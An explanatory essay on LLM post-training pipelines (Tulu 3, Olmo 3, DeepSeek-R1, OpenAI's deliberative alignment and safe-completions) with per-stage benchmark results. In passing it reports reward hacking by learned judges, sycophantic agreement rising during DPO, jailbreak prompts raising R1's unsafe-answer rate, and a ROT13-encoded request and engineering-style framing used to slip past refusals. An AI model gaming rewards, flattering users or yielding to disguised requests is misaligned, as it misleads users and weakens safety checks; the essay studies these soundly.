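During RLVR, the policy's average score also usually fell as it moved away from its starting point, even when it did well on the skill being trained. The team therefore evaluated the 8B model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval. This selection somewhat raises the reported gains on those two benchmarks.

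### What each stage added to Tulu 3

These are the results for the 8B model. The last two columns divide the change since SFT between the two later stages.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | DPO's share | RLVR's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 91% | 9% |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 86% | 14% |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 71% | 29% |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 86% | 14% |
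| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 78% of the loss | 22% of the loss |

The comparison doesn't include a score for the pretrained model, so we can't calculate how much of the total improvement came from SFT. But the choice of demonstrations probably mattered more than either DPO or RLVR. An 8B Llama model averaged 48.3 after SFT on the older Tulu 2 demonstrations and about 60 after SFT on the Tulu 3 demonstrations. This difference of roughly 12 points is more than twice the combined gain from DPO and RLVR.

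In the table, DPO accounts for most of the later improvement and RLVR adds a little more. But 43% of DPO's average gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.4 to 33.5. A model judges that benchmark, and a model also labeled the training pairs, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the two judges share.

RLVR's share of the mathematics gain depends heavily on the benchmark. On DeepMind Mathematics, which the team had set aside during development, the 8B model scored 32.3 after SFT, 33.0 after DPO and 35.4 after RLVR. RLVR accounts for 77% of the gain after SFT on this benchmark, compared with 14% on MATH. Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting explains much of the difference. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models also used LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it caused problems.

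The effect of RLVR also depends on the size of the model. For the 405B model, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3 in only 75 steps. All of the improvement came from training with the verifier, although the team had switched the RLVR data to MATH problems alone. The 70B model had the same average, 76.2, before and after RLVR, but its GSM8K score was already 93.5 before RLVR.

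DPO and RLVR each lowered the 8B and 70B models' scores on the institute's own safety measure. At 405B, DPO lowered the score from 87.7 to 85.5, but RLVR raised it to 86.7. The 8B model's score fell most on prompts designed to get around its safety training, from 88.3 after SFT to 69.7 after DPO and 62.0 after RLVR. It rose slightly, from 90.4 to 93.3, on a test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. GPT-4o's four criteria rewarded helpfulness and honesty but didn't mention harm, and the verifier didn't check for it either. This may explain the losses, since neither reward reinforced the safe behavior the models had learned from the demonstrations.

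Meta trained its assistants from the same pretrained models, which allows a rare comparison between two complete recipes. Tulu 3 did better on the development benchmarks, averaging 65.1 to Meta's 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B. Meta's models did better on the benchmarks the institute had set aside, by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. Nobody outside Meta knows whether it used those benchmarks during development, so the comparison doesn't settle which recipe generalizes better.

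### Olmo 3 changes what supplies the feedback

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the order of SFT, DPO and RL but changed the feedback in DPO and RL. It also used the institute's own pretrained models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes a long chain of thought before answering, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The institute also trained versions that skip SFT and DPO, for research on RL itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists six 7B versions of this kind.

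For Think, the team collected about 2.3 million demonstrations, mostly with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and another open reasoning model, QwQ-32B. After SFT on these, further imitation no longer helped. Continuing SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, lowered a development version's average score from 70.3 to 64.5.

Yet the same kind of response was useful in a comparison. The team paired each Qwen3 32B response with one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO, which raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. This method, called *delta learning*, is the best evidence in either project that a model can still learn from comparisons when demonstrations no longer help. SFT trains the model to imitate the Qwen3 32B responses, even where its own would have been better. DPO only needs the chosen response to be better than the rejected one in useful ways, so the model can end up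 better than if it had imitated the chosen response directly.

The team assumed that the larger model's response was better in each of these pairs, without using a judge. For Instruct, it added pairs ranked by GPT-4.1, but its first attempt brought no gain, even with a better judge and better responses than before. Nearly all the responses were good, so the pairs contained little contrast. The judged pairs became useful once the team always included responses from a weak model and used the worst response as the rejected one. Combining judged and unjudged pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

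In Olmo 3's RL stage, Qwen3 32B acted as a judge and scored general chat responses from 0 to 1, while verifiers still scored mathematics, code and instructions with checkable constraints. Chat made up about 20% of the roughly 105,000 prompts for Think. Many of the chat prompts came with a reference answer for the judge to compare against. The judge seems to have assessed quality without one only for the WildChat prompts, about 7% of the total.

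Olmo 3 used a modified form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. The team made this change to stop very easy and very hard questions from getting too much weight. It also keeps tiny differences between a judge's scores from becoming large advantages. The team removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model too, and reported no harm from doing so.

Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge with protecting chat quality. RL on only checkable instructions raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. With the full mix of tasks, the model reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score. The full mix also added mathematics and code, so the experiment can't isolate the judge's effect. The policy got lower training rewards on the mix than on a single type of task but did at least as well on benchmarks, which suggests that variety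 reduced reward hacking.

### Testing what the stage scores mean

Ettinger and colleagues call RL "the cherry on top". They released Think 32B after 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 17 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
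| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (new types of constraint) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

In Olmo 3, RL accounted for 47% of the average gain since SFT after 750 steps and 70% after 2,300 steps, when the team stopped only because it ran out of computing power. A stage's share depends on when the developer stops it, so Tulu 3's 9% for RLVR seems to be weaker evidence of how much verifiers can contribute.

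During the longer RL run, the AlpacaEval score fell back to its SFT level, even though a judge was rewarding chat responses throughout. The safety score rose by almost 15 points in the second part of the run, and it's unclear why. RL had no separate safety category, but some chat prompts came from Tulu 3's demonstrations, which included safety examples.

A small late gain could also mean that earlier stages had left little to improve. Testing this requires models that skip a stage. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K from both an SFT model and a DPO model. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point, and stronger starting models usually did better on test problems. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, Ettinger and colleagues published all four combinations of SFT with or without DPO and with or without RLVR, using 1,000 steps wherever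 they ran RLVR.

| Benchmark | SFT only | SFT + DPO | SFT + RLVR | SFT + DPO + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

On average, RLVR adds 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points after it, so the gains from the two methods are nearly additive. The 0.4-point difference is small enough to be noise, especially since each score comes from a single evaluation run. The averages therefore provide little support for the idea that DPO had left little room for improvement.

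Results on particular skills support this claim much more strongly. On AIME 2025, RLVR adds 4.8 points to the SFT model but only 1.5 to the DPO model, because DPO and RLVR can each deliver much of the same improvement. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, RLVR helps the SFT model and slightly hurts the DPO model. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, RLVR adds more after DPO (6.4 points instead of 4.9) because DPO had lowered the score, so some of RLVR's apparent contribution is recovering what DPO lost.

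A gain late in training can also be the recovery of a skill the model had earlier. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B began its SFT from the Think model that scored 57.6 on AIME 2025. Training it to answer directly cut this to 7.2. DPO then raised the score to 20.4, and RL raised it to 32.5. RL added 12.1 points to Instruct but only 1.9 to Think, which started RL at 62.7. Instruct had far more room to improve, and the model it came from could already solve many of these problems with a long chain of thought. The two RL runs also used different prompts and length limits, so room to improve is only part of the explanation.

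Practical limits affect which stages a model gets. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later model from the same research program that has a different architecture, reuses Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages, and stops before RL. Its developers present it as a preliminary version, so leaving out RL doesn't mean they consider it unnecessary.

Stage scores also miss behavior that the benchmarks don't measure, such as sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of it than training on the delta-learning pairs alone, in which the larger model's response is assumed to be better.

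## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning finds the skill, and demonstrations make it readable

In Tulu 3 and Olmo 3, demonstrations taught the model each skill and RL then improved it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wanted its model to discover skills through RL instead. While developing R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, its researchers suspected that human demonstrations limit what a model can learn. When people write a solution, they often omit the moments when they checked a step or gave up on a bad idea, so a model that imitates them gets no practice at either. Imitation also keeps the model close to methods people already use.

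DeepSeek instead gave a pretrained model hard questions with checkable answers and rewarded correct answers, without specifying how the model should reason. It added demonstrations afterward to make the reasoning readable and to cover tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for every stage and includes a long supplement. The evidence supports some parts of this view much better than others.

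### R1-Zero: reasoning without demonstrations

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RL. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The researchers used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They gave no guidance on how to reason, because they wanted to see what RL would produce without it.

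The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked the answer, either by comparing it with a known solution or by running code against tests. The other checked that the model had used the tags. DeepSeek's questions for reasoning RL included about 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic.

The training did not score individual reasoning steps. DeepSeek had tried process reward models, which judge each step, but abandoned them. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to check for correctness, and DeepSeek concluded that using a learned judge of steps inevitably leads to reward hacking.

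Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Its responses grew to thousands of tokens, although the reward didn't favor length.

The researchers also counted words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned to reconsider its own work. The counts are weaker evidence than the accuracy, because longer responses contain more of most words. DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped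 at that point, so some of the late improvement came from the higher limit.

R1-Zero was a poor assistant, however. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. On AlpacaEval 2 it scored 24.7, compared with 70.0 for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model with conventional post-training. On IFEval, R1-Zero scored 46.6, below the pretrained model's 58.6. RL seems to have damaged instruction following, which the reward didn't measure beyond the use of tags.

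### What the base model could already do

DeepSeek presents R1-Zero's reasoning as emerging during RL, but the supplement suggests that pretraining also contributed. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model had therefore seen a significant volume of reasoning. According to DeepSeek, this exposure allowed the model to generate plausible solutions, and RL could then identify the good ones and make them more likely. This is close to Lambert's description of post-training as elicitation.

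To check how much this exposure mattered, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from August 2024. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B couldn't have trained on o1's output. After about 10,000 RL updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 AIME, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

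RL can therefore improve reasoning a good deal without any text from earlier reasoning models. But Qwen2-Math-7B had already been trained specifically for mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that RL can create the skill from nothing.

The method also failed on smaller models in DeepSeek's early experiments. After RL, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters wrote longer, more repetitive responses but did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and DeepSeek concluded that RL from a base model requires a large one. Its result with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that size is only part of the reason. A small model with enough mathematics in its pretraining may solve some hard problems by chance, which gives RL something to reinforce.

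### Cold-start data from R1-Zero's own reasoning

For R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and began with SFT on a few thousand long chains of thought, most of them made from R1-Zero's output.

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of varied reasoning questions several times each.
2. DeepSeek kept the responses that had a correct final answer and a readable format. Mathematics software compared the answers, and simple rules removed responses with repetition or mixed languages.
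3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek used these rewrites as examples to prompt a language model to rewrite the rest, and people checked the results.
4. DeepSeek-V3 cleaned up the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. It also wrote a short solution for the user, because R1-Zero had given only the bare answer. Its instructions were to add no reasoning that the original didn't contain.

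Most of the problem-solving in these demonstrations thus came from RL, while people and DeepSeek-V3 changed how it was written. This let DeepSeek use a supervised start without giving up its objection to human demonstrations, but it also means that R1 doesn't test that objection. DeepSeek published no direct test, which would compare two copies of the base model given the same RL, one of them after SFT on solutions by human experts.

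In the revised paper, DeepSeek describes its motive for the cold start as "primarily product-driven". It believed users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like someone thinking in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, since it reflects the company's design choices and isn't evidence of human-like intelligence.

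If a cold start only improves the style of the reasoning, a developer who doesn't care about readability could skip it.

### From the cold start to the finished model

The first RL stage used verifiers, as R1-Zero's training had. DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*, the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

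DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. Ignoring the format reward, a correct answer with 90% of its reasoning in the right language would earn 1.9, and a wrong answer with fully consistent language would earn 1. Wrong answers in the same group can therefore earn different rewards. When they do, GRPO favors the one with the most consistent language, so the model learns to stay in one language even from questions it can't solve.

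DeepSeek tested the new reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same cold-start data. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as RL continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer readable reasoning.

The experiment shows that demonstrations alone don't keep the reasoning readable. The model had learned from them to use language consistently, but RL for correct answers gradually undid this. R1's readability therefore depends on the rule in the reward as well as on the cold start. The drop in coding performance may not be the same size in R1, which is almost a hundred times larger than the model tested.

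DeepSeek also set a very loose clipping limit in GRPO. A token's probability could grow to eleven times its value under the policy that generated the response before clipping stopped the update. A tighter limit would have blocked learning from many tokens and hurt performance, while a looser one could have made training unstable.

After this stage, DeepSeek kept text generated by the RL model but not the model's weights. It used rejection sampling to collect correct responses to reasoning prompts, then removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 demonstrations. Another 200,000, which reused part of DeepSeek-V3's data, covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought for some of these prompts, but not for simple greetings.

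The company then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on all 800,000 examples for two or three passes. General tasks made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because reasoning responses were much longer. If the loss gave every token equal weight, most of the training signal came from reasoning.

The second RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. Verifiers scored reasoning tasks throughout, and two reward models scored general prompts in the last 400 steps. DeepSeek stopped there because longer training on the reward models' scores could lead to reward hacking.

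The *helpfulness reward model* was trained on pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. It scored only the final answer, so that users' preferences would interfere less with the reasoning. DeepSeek also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favor long answers.

The *safety reward model* was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It scored each response on its own, covering the chain of thought as well as the answer because harmful material could appear in either. Every general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its responses received only that set's score, so the safety model didn't penalize harmful answers to helpfulness prompts.

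### What changed at each stage

DeepSeek calls the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 had only the cold start, Dev2 added the first RL stage, and Dev3 was the pretrained model after SFT on the 800,000 demonstrations.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
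| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (a model judges hard chat prompts) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 was trained from the pretrained model, not from R1-Zero, so its lower AIME score (59.0, compared with 77.9 for R1-Zero) is not damage from the cold start. The pretrained model scored 15.6, so a few thousand demonstrations produced about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero got from 10,400 steps of RL. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

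Dev1's 25-point lead over R1-Zero on IFEval also has two sources. About half is Dev1's improvement on the pretrained model's score of 58.6, and the other half is R1-Zero's decline from that score during RL.

The cold start brought Dev1 above R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench, where Dev1 scored 23.2 on the hardest problems and R1-Zero scored 17.1. This is surprising because most of the demonstrations came from R1-Zero. Filtering for correct answers may have helped, or the cleaner format may have made the code more usable.

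The first RL stage raised the AIME score by 15 points and the CNMO score by 16. It barely changed IFEval and slightly lowered ArenaHard. Rewarding correct answers mainly improved the skills the reward measured, but this time it didn't harm instruction following. The cold start may have protected that skill, but it's hard to be sure because this run also differed from R1-Zero's in its reward and length limit.

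Dev3 is the best evidence that demonstrations can teach a model a skill that another model learned through RL. Dev3 was not trained with RL itself, yet it scored 78.1 on the AIME, compared with 74.0 for the RL model that generated its reasoning examples. Keeping only correct responses probably explains how Dev3 could outperform that model. The new software engineering data also helped raise the Aider-Polyglot score by 19 points.

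DeepSeek found a similar pattern in smaller models. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL, and that copy scored 47.0% on the AIME. Another copy, trained with SFT on the 800,000 demonstrations and no RL, scored 72.6%. For a small model, imitating a stronger model clearly worked better than running RL directly. Someone still has to train the stronger model first, and DeepSeek expects further progress to require larger base models and more RL.

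### How much the judge contributed

DeepSeek says it needs both RL and SFT. With RL, the model can improve its reasoning by exploring approaches that human examples don't contain, which SFT alone would not allow. SFT covers tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define and RL alone would invite reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL post-training, sums up R1's sequence as "imitation to establish form, reinforcement to push judgment".

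The final stage fits neither description well. It raised AlpacaEval 2 from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, the largest gains on open-ended tasks after the cold start. DeepSeek assigns these tasks to SFT, but the improvement came during RL. DeepSeek published no scores from step 1,300, just before it added the reward models that act as judges, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from them. The judges are the most likely cause, because the earlier RL stage, which had none, raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 5.7 points.

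As with Tulu 3, some of this gain may reflect preferences that the judges share. DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to have DeepSeek-V3 compare responses for the helpfulness reward model, so the policy trained on a reward based on much the same grading instructions as the test. In both training and testing, the judge received only the final answer.

Human votes are a more independent check. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. A few days after its release, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model in the site's ranking that corrects for style, including length and formatting. R1 was a good assistant by human standards too, though the votes don't show how much the final stage contributed.

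The results for safety were much worse. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers added prompts meant to get around the safety training, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and DeepSeek-V3's to 36.4%. DeepSeek's online service has a separate filter, in which DeepSeek-V3 reviews suspicious conversations, and this brought R1's rate down to 4.3%.

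DeepSeek gives no safety scores for the intermediate models, so the safety reward model may have helped somewhat, but it didn't make R1's refusals robust. One possible reason is that R1 had at most 400 steps of RL with this reward, after far more training on mathematics and code.

### Why R1 still trails R1-Zero on two benchmarks

R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, where it finished 4.3 points lower, or on CNMO, where it finished 9.3 points lower. Of the paper's results, this one best fits the idea that demonstrations limit reasoning. DeepSeek also says that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human assumptions allow.

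However, a simpler possible explanation for R1-Zero's lead on these two benchmarks is that it had more RL on reasoning. It used about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for R1, and could write up to 65,536 tokens in the last part of its training, twice the limit in R1's first RL stage. R1 was also slightly better on the AIME and much better at programming, which is hard to explain if demonstrations had put a general limit on its reasoning.

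The language-consistency reward, another possible cause, probably explains little of the gap on CNMO. It penalizes reasoning that switches languages even when the answer is right, but in DeepSeek's small ablation, it barely lowered mathematics performance.

### What DeepSeek kept and changed

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a recipe that relies even more on demonstrations from RL models. DeepSeek used large amounts of RL to train a separate specialist model for each of several areas, including mathematics, programming, logic and search. The specialists then generated the training data for the final model. After training on this data, the final model scored only slightly below the specialists, and further RL closed the gap.

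For V3.2, DeepSeek also combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage, because a model that trains on them in sequence can forget what it learned earlier. DeepSeek kept the verifiers and the language-consistency reward, and added a penalty for long responses. For general tasks, a language model judged responses against a list of criteria specific to each prompt. R1 had trained with its judges for only 400 steps, whereas this mixed stage lasted for thousands. Like Olmo 3, V3.2 no longer divided by the standard deviation in GRPO.

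This time the cold start had a different purpose, which was to get the model to call tools, such as a search engine, in the middle of its reasoning. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but few that combined them, so it wrote system prompts that told the model to do both. The results were unreliable, but the model "occasionally" produced the right kind of response, which was enough for RL to start improving from.

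This is the plainest form of the success-rate argument for a cold start, and it has little to do with readability. DeepSeek used a similar test when it built artificial tasks for general agents, keeping only the 4,417 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

An experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, gives a rough idea of how much practical limits reduce performance. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and relaxed the length penalty. DeepSeek also gave it training on mathematical proofs, which had been left out of R1's RL data. Speciale scored 96.0 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 93.1 for the regular model, and 99.2 compared with 92.5 on HMMT, another mathematics competition. It used about 23,000 tokens per AIME question, while the regular model used 16,000. As with R1-Zero, the model trained with fewer concessions to users was better at mathematics.

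In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist still goes through SFT and then GRPO, but DeepSeek now says SFT establishes "foundational capabilities" and RL refines them. This is closer to the conventional view than to the argument for R1-Zero, which skipped SFT so that the model could find its own way of reasoning.

V4 also replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The loss compares the student $\pi_\theta$ with the specialists $\pi_{E_1}, \dots, \pi_{E_N}$ on responses that the student has written:

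$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from a specialist's, and $w_i$ sets how much that specialist counts. Unlike GRPO, this method gives the student a separate correction at each token. DeepSeek chose it because mixed RL or merging the specialists' weights often made the combined model worse than the specialists.

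The other large change is that V4 has no separate reward model that outputs a score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy judges responses against written criteria, and RL trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores highly robust and requires few human labels. However, a model may overlook the same faults when it grades a response as when it writes one.

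## Deliberative alignment: demonstrations carry the rules, and a judge trains their use

No program can check whether an assistant was right to decline a request, so safety training usually relies on a judge. OpenAI published a complete judge-based recipe, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it for its o-series reasoning models. It is the clearest published example of post-training in which demonstrations teach the model written rules and a judge with access to the same rules then trains the model to apply them.

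OpenAI traces many failures of earlier models to two causes. The models had no time to think about borderline requests before answering, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labeled examples, which often leave the rules unclear. Suppose the examples show a model refusing to help someone steal a car and agreeing to help someone repair one. These examples fit a ban on discussing car theft, but they also fit a narrower ban on giving practical instructions for it. Only the narrower ban would let the model answer a question about the methods thieves commonly use. A demonstration that cites the rule can show which ban applies.

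### How the rules get into the model

The recipe has five steps.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gathers prompts that belong to known safety categories, such as privacy or illicit behavior. For each prompt, the model also receives the specification for that category, then writes a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A judge with access to the specification scores these responses, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
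4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the request, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. In RL, the model answers safety prompts without the specification. The same judge, which still has the specification, provides the reward.

People write the specifications but don't write or label the responses. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) argue that fewer people will be qualified to label responses as models become more capable. They would rather save human expertise for evaluation.

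The model and the judge have different information at each step.

| Step | In the model's prompt | What the judge receives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing demonstrations | Request and specification | Not involved |
| Filtering | Not involved | Request, response and specification |
| SFT | Request only | Not involved |
| RL | Request only | Request, answer and specification |

Steps 2 and 4 together are a form of *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without a text as it did when the text was in its prompt. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the specification, $z$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the answer. The starting model $\pi_0$ writes the demonstration with the specification in view, but the loss leaves the specification out:

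$$(z, y) \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, s), \qquad L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)$$

Suppose a chain of thought quotes ten tokens of policy. If the policy were still in the prompt, the model could copy them and might give each one a probability of 0.95, for a total loss of about 0.5. Without the policy, it might give each one a probability of 0.2, for a loss of about 16. Training therefore strongly pushes the model to predict these tokens better, which it can do only by storing the wording in its parameters. It also has to learn which rules apply to which requests, because only the deleted text contained that information.

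Training on these demonstrations teaches the model only the parts of the specification that their chains of thought mention. If no demonstration cites an exception, the model is unlikely to learn it. The model also learns any wrong paraphrase of the specification that the judge misses.

OpenAI published a demonstration from a later version of the method, in which a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds hidden in a bag. In its chain of thought, the model identifies this as a request for "highly actionable instructions" that would help with theft, notes that the policy disallows them, and plans a refusal. It then explains the legal risk to the user and suggests saving up for the earbuds. The reasoning contains only a phrase from the policy, so a model trained on such examples could learn the policy's vocabulary before it learns exactly what the policy allows.

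Constitutional AI, by contrast, left its principles out of the demonstrations. OpenAI argues that a model does not learn the rules themselves when developers use them only to produce labels. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes OpenAI's method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought.

### What RL adds, and what the judge can't see

The demonstrations come from a model that had the rules in its prompt. During RL, the judge is given the specification but the model being trained is not. If the model fails to recall an exception and refuses a permitted request, the judge can compare the refusal with the specification and give it a low score. SFT doesn't provide this correction because it never scores the model's own outputs.

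Guan and colleagues describe SFT as process supervision and RL as outcome supervision. SFT trains the model on the reasoning itself and gives it a strong tendency to consider the rules. RL rewards the result and refines the reasoning that leads to it. Outside OpenAI, *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that RL improved safety more broadly than SFT on a public set of safety demonstrations, which gives some support for adding the RL stage.

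In OpenAI's 2025 version of the method, the reward models score only the request and the final answer. Rewarding the chain of thought too would risk encouraging reasoning that sounds compliant, whether or not it determines the answer. DeepSeek took that risk with R1, whose safety reward model also scored the chain of thought.

The disadvantage is that such a judge can't check whether the model reached a good answer by applying the right rule. Guan and colleagues hope to train models that are "right for the right reasons". If the reward covers only the answer, the model has to learn those reasons mostly from the demonstrations, and RL could gradually change the reasoning as long as the answers still scored well.

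In OpenAI's main example of the method working as intended, a user encoded a request with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and told o1 not to print the decoded text. The user wanted an untraceable way to pay for a pornography site so that the police couldn't find them. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, noted that running such a site might be legal, and identified the wish to evade the police as the problem. It then recalled the rule against helping people break the law and refused. A model that had only learned to refuse prompts containing certain words might have missed the request, since the encoding hid those words.

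OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a test of prompts that try to get around safety training, and XSTest, a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Compared with the other models, o1 refused more of the harmful requests without refusing more of the harmless ones.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and this alone could help it recognize a disguised request. OpenAI would probably agree in part, since the method depends on the model having time to reason.

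### Safe-completions: judging the answer instead of the request

The first version of deliberative alignment taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse. That decision depends heavily on what the user seems to want, and users can disguise their intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

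OpenAI responded with *safe-completion* training, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025. This training aims to make the model give as much help as the policy permits, whatever the user's intent appears to be. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the pyrotechnics request, it withheld the figures, pointed the user to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

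The method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment but changes both. In the SFT stage, the instructions for writing demonstrations now ask the model to choose one of three response modes:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't rule it out
- a refusal with redirection, which briefly explains the problem and offers alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

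OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. The old policy focused on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, while the new one focuses on whether the response would make a harmful act meaningfully easier. The model can therefore describe in general terms how car thieves operate but can't give a working method. If the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to provide even general information.

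### The product reward in three cases

In the RL stage, one reward model scores the safety of response $i$ and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

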